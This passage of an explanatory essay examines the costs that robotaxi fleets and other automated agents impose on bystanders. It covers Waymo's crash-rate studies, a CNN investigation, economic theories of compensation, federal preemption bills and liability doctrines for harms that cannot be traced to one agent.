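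Website owners go further and claim that automated visitors need their consent to enter at all. Many state their wishes in robots.txt, which has little legal force.

### How the cars compare with human drivers

The companies' argument depends on how often their cars crash. Researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same places. It is hard to count the same kinds of crash for both groups, because companies have to report many minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report theirs.

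*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, a Waymo-led group. Di Lillo and colleagues instead compared liability insurance claims with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of their larger study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, made an independent comparison with about 222 billion miles of human driving, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

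| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with any reported injury |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
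| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries |

Waymo's cars also did better than people driving the newest cars with driver assistance, a tougher comparison than the average driver. Di Lillo and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, about 185 instead of 1,026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about three instead of 58. Because three is such a small count, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. Even 85% would be a very large reduction. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, because human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance at the US average of a little over one death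 per 100 million miles.

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers in one city, Austin. The data ended in 2024, before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public, so the result probably reflects few miles. Even so, the national figure may not apply in every city. The cars also drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, the company's human benchmarks were for surface streets, which would exclude the freeways where California later banned the cars.

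Measuring crashes per mile also makes robotaxis look a little safer, because they drive some of those miles empty. If 40% of a fleet's miles carry nobody, a crash rate 68% below the human rate per mile is only 47% below it per passenger-mile (0.32 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.53). A 95% reduction would shrink only to 92%.

### What CNN found

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a June 2026 CNN investigation into problems that crash rates mostly leave out. The reporters used government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos to document hundreds of incidents. Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to give way to pedestrians, interfered with emergency workers and drove into flooded streets. A cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered when she collided with Waymo cars blocking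 a bike lane.

San Francisco officials said that police officers often had to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff also asked the police to check on passengers who hadn't got out at the end of a ride, and officers sometimes found them drunk and asleep. Waymo said it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

Waymo also said that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. CNN's collection doesn't provide a rate that could contradict this, because it came from people who had complained, sued or filmed something. But the fraction of rides with incidents is a poor measure for bystanders, because a problem can be rare per ride and still recur at one address, as it did for people living near 85 North Point Street, the site of the 577 parking tickets. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of driverless cars, told CNN that robotaxis were replacing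 one set of transport problems with another.

### Do fewer injuries justify the other costs?

Robotaxis make many bystanders better off, because pedestrians benefit from the lower crash rate even if they never ride in one. Others lose sleep or wait longer for an ambulance, and nobody compensates them.

Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay. Suppose robotaxis prevent $1 million worth of injuries a year in a city and cost 200 residents of one street $500 each in lost sleep. The change passes because the $1 million gain exceeds the $100,000 loss. That gain is also large enough to compensate the residents, so the test supports keeping the cars but gives no reason to leave the residents uncompensated.

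There are practical reasons not to pay everyone. A city that tried to compensate the neighbours of bus routes and fire stations for every disturbed night would spend much of the money on working out how much it owed. Most people put up with small disturbances because they cause some themselves. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of liability on this idea, in which people owe compensation when they impose far greater risks on others than others impose on them.

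This arrangement works less well for fleets because a shared policy can repeatedly burden the same household, which imposes no similar burden on Waymo.

It also matters whether the benefit depends on the harm. Waymo's cars prevented no injuries by honking at each other in a parking lot at 4 am, so their safety record did not justify the honking. At dark traffic lights, however, the checks that caused the traffic jam were there to prevent crashes. Before accepting an operator's claim that the benefits outweigh the harms, a regulator should ask whether an update could remove the harm and keep the benefit.

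### Three grounds for a demand

A claimant might justify a demand by showing that it suffers the harm, can verify the fault, or has legal power to compel a fix. The table shows which of these grounds each main claimant has.

| Claimant | Bears the cost? | Can verify the fault? | Can compel a fix? | One outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin | Yes | Yes, from the routers' firmware | No | Netgear gave it $375,000, and it kept answering the routers |
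| San Francisco | Yes | Obstructions, but not their rate or cause | No | A state commission let robotaxis expand over its objections in 2023 |
| Austin's school district | Yes, through its students | Violations, but not their cause | No | Waymo twice refused to stop driving at school hours |
| Santa Monica and its residents | Yes | The noise, but not every source | Only through a court | A judge banned overnight charging, and an appeal court suspended the ban |
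| Read the Docs | Yes | Yes, from its server logs | No, but it can block crawlers | The company behind a faulty crawler paid the bill |
| Amazon | Disputed | It can detect the agents | Only through a court | An appeal court cancelled its order against Perplexity |
| California's DMV | No | Yes, it can demand evidence | Yes, through permits | Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| NHTSA | No | Yes, it can demand video and software data | Yes, through recalls | Waymo recalled 3,067 cars, and NHTSA later began reviewing the remedy |
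| Waymo | Very little | Yes, better than anyone | Yes, by updating its cars | It stopped the honking after about three weeks |

No claimant in the table both suffers the harm and can compel a fix by its own decision. The regulators who can compel one depend on others to report the harm.

Any bystander harmed by a fleet should be able to demand an answer from its operator, including the cause, a date for the fix and a way to check it. They shouldn't have to prove that the agents share a fault, because almost no bystander could do so without the operator's software and logs. But they shouldn't get to dictate the remedy, because they may choose one that moves the harm to another street. They may also be wrong about the cause, as University of Wisconsin staff were when they blocked the routers and made the flood of traffic worse.

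An order to suspend service needs legal authority because it also deprives customers of the service. But a body with that authority doesn't always choose the right problem to address. The commission that approved San Francisco's robotaxis in 2023 assessed a plan for passengers' safety while the city was complaining that the cars blocked fire engines.

### A say for everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

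In Westchester, the Los Angeles neighbourhood where Waymo's cars waited between rides, the principle clearly gives residents a say, and they got one through their council member. But cars that leave Westchester have to wait somewhere else, and nobody can know which other residents they will affect until Waymo chooses the streets.

Goodin identified this circularity as the main difficulty with the principle. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who belongs to it. He concluded that a consistent version must include everyone any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody. For Westchester, that could mean giving everyone in Los Angeles a say in where the cars park.

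Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in 2010 that a person's influence should be proportional to their stake. A resident who wakes every night would count for more than a rider who waits an extra minute. This rule is more practical, but someone still has to measure the stakes, and the operator has most of the data.

### Harm in both directions

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, stopping the machinery protects the doctor but harms the confectioner. Coase thought people should ask which harm to avoid, and that the neighbours might settle this themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

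A faulty crawler cost Read the Docs about $5,000. Suppose an engineer could have added the missing check for $500. If the site has the right to refuse the traffic, the crawler's operator will spend $500 to avoid a $5,000 bill. If the operator has the right to crawl, the site can offer the operator $1,000 to add the check, and both are better off. The crawler gets fixed either way, and the law only determines who pays.

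The main objection is that bargaining is rarely this easy, as Coase stressed. Read the Docs could at least email the operator, but SourceHut didn't know who was sending its traffic, so it had nobody to negotiate with. Where people can't bargain, the side with the legal right usually gets its way, even if the other side loses more. Someone therefore has to decide which side should start with the right.

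### Who can avoid the cost most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party would then have a reason to avoid it.

When Netgear designed its routers, it could have entered the address of its own time server at almost no cost. The University of Wisconsin had to investigate the flood of requests from the routers, negotiate with the company and keep answering the routers for years. Calabresi's rule puts the cost on Netgear because it could have avoided the harm most cheaply, and the $375,000 it gave the university was probably less than the full cost.

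The objection to the rule is that who can limit the damage most cheaply may change over time. Once Netgear had sold routers that it couldn't update, that party was the university, which could answer the routers' requests. A court that looked only at that moment would leave the cost with the victim, and a manufacturer could protect itself by selling devices it couldn't fix. The court should therefore start from the design stage.

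Timing matters less for robotaxis because the operator can change the policy both before a release and after a complaint. The operator will therefore usually be the cheapest avoider of a shared fault at both times. There are exceptions, such as when one driveway confuses the cars because a sign is missing and the city can put it up.

### How federal law overrides state rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this *preemption*. Congress can write it into a statute, or a court can infer it from a conflict between federal and state rules. States can similarly preempt city laws, as Texas has done for driverless cars.

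Federal vehicle safety law already preempts state law in a limited way. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not set a different standard for it. NHTSA has no performance standard for driving software yet, so states have a good deal of room to set their own.

Traditionally, the federal government regulated vehicles and the states regulated drivers. The software that drives a robotaxi is both part of the vehicle and its driver. A rule that traffic must give way to fire engines is ordinary traffic law, but a rule that software must recognise a siren looks like a vehicle standard. If Congress overrides state rules on the performance of driving systems but preserves state traffic law, courts will have to decide which category a state rule belongs to.

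The SELF DRIVE Act would require a company to prepare a *safety case*, an organised argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, which the company could certify itself. According to PolicyRisk, states and cities could no longer enforce laws that stop a company from making or selling a system with the required safety case. They would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance. The Act would also override some state rules that require companies to report crash data.

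It is unclear whether California's freeway ban could survive this bill. The DMV could defend it as a traffic measure, and Waymo could answer that the ban blocks a system with a valid safety case.

Brooks (2026), head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee in January that some of the bills before it were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" and would eliminate state and local protections. He also objected that the SELF DRIVE draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Without them, a city would struggle to check whether a company had considered that its vehicles might block fire engines.

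### Would a patchwork cost lives?

Local rules that keep robotaxis off the road could lead to more deaths if human drivers cover the same miles. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid one crash with serious or fatal injuries for about every 4.9 million miles they drive. In the spring of 2026 they were driving nearly 4 million miles a week, judging by the 220 million miles that Waymo (2026) had reported up to March. If human drivers had covered all those miles instead, there would have been a little under one more such crash each week. Keeping robotaxis out of a large city for years could therefore lead to many deaths, while closing one street to empty cars at night would have almost no effect.

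A driving policy can also adapt to local rules more easily than an ordinary car part such as a bumper, because it can use different rules in different places. Each version still needs testing. If every city chose freely among ten yes-or-no rules, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, but Waymo would have to test at most 13, one for each of its operating areas. The testing burden grows with every new city, so the complaint would be more serious from a company that served 500 cities.

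A patchwork of regulators can also help bystanders elsewhere, as California's freeway order did. A single national regulator could have stopped the rides everywhere, but if it had failed to act, no other regulator could have stepped in.

### Where the bills stand

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the SELF DRIVE Act together, but Dingell withdrew her sponsorship of the version before the House and voted against it. The Act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of driverless vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A subcommittee sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee on 10 February 2026 by 12 votes to 11, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Opponents objected to its limits on state power and its weak reporting requirements.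 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency workers. The bill does not appear to have had another vote.

A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks as part of a five-year plan for transport spending. The House Transportation Committee approved it on 22 May. Holland & Knight (2026) describes its truck rules as a move away from state-by-state regulation. According to the Office of Rep. Fong, who wrote the rules, they would override state laws that require a human driver in highly automated trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) more cautiously predicts that the bill will preempt "at least some" state and local rules.

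The old transport law was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended its programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The BUILD America bill was still pending in mid-September (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). In early December Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, was seeking another extension, to September 2027 (Planetizen, 2026, *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout*). That extension would remove the immediate pressure to pass the rules for trucks. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again.

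Mullin's bill on emergency workers faces the same deadline. Unlike the SELF DRIVE Act, it would impose duties directly for the benefit of bystanders. Companies would also have to give every fire and police department in their area a guide to handling their cars, and update it within five days of an important change.

A different bill could cover software agents. In June, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

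### When nobody can tell which agent did it

Bystanders can also sue. The SELF DRIVE Act would preserve liability under common law, which judges develop case by case, but similar wording in the existing vehicle law has not protected every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because a federal standard had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints.

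If a robotaxi's beeping wakes residents, a court doesn't need to know which car beeped, because one company runs the whole fleet. Proof is harder when the agents belong to several companies. California's courts developed two ways to handle this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify which of about 200 companies had made it. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each of which would pay according to its share of the market.

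A website could adapt the second approach by using its logs to calculate each crawler's share of the traffic. California's supreme court later ruled that each drug company owes only its own share. Under that rule, if crawlers added $5,000 to the site's monthly bill and the operators it could identify sent 60% of crawler requests, the site would recover $3,000 and bear the other $2,000 itself. Operators that hid their identity would pay nothing. Courts have also seldom used market shares outside drug cases.

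Sometimes nobody can tell whether the fleet caused a particular harm at all. In a blackout, some ambulances would be late without any robotaxis on the road. Suppose that number is 10, and that stalled robotaxis raise it to 16. The probability that the robotaxis delayed any particular one of them is

$$\frac{16-10}{16} = 37.5\%$$

To win an ordinary civil claim, a patient must show a more than 50% chance that the fleet delayed their ambulance. Each of the 16 patients could show only a 37.5% chance, so all of them would lose, even though the fleet had delayed six of the ambulances. Under *proportional liability*, which some courts use in medical cases, each patient would recover 37.5% of their loss. The operator would then pay about the right total, but ten patients would receive money for delays the fleet hadn't caused.

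Language-model agents raise a further problem because several companies may have helped build one agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from the developer that trains a model, through companies that adapt it, to the user and finally the "recipient", who had no part in producing the agent's action. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and users have the opposite problem. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible, at least in regulated industries, and give the developer and the adapting companies a share that reflects what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells both models and services built on them, funded the work, though the proposal would increase the responsibility of companies like it.

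Reed and colleagues also discuss the argument that the law can't easily blame people for AI errors that nobody could foresee. This argument is more convincing for users than for developers. A user who gives an agent one task can't be expected to foresee a failure that happens once in 23,500 runs, but a developer whose agents perform a million similar tasks should expect about 43 such failures. The developer can't predict which runs will fail, but it can measure the failure rate and change the model. When every copy shares a fault, the developer often has the combination of knowledge and control that Reed and colleagues fear is missing.

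The EU has made some of these claims easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It would not compensate someone for missing a bus or a website owner for a larger hosting bill.
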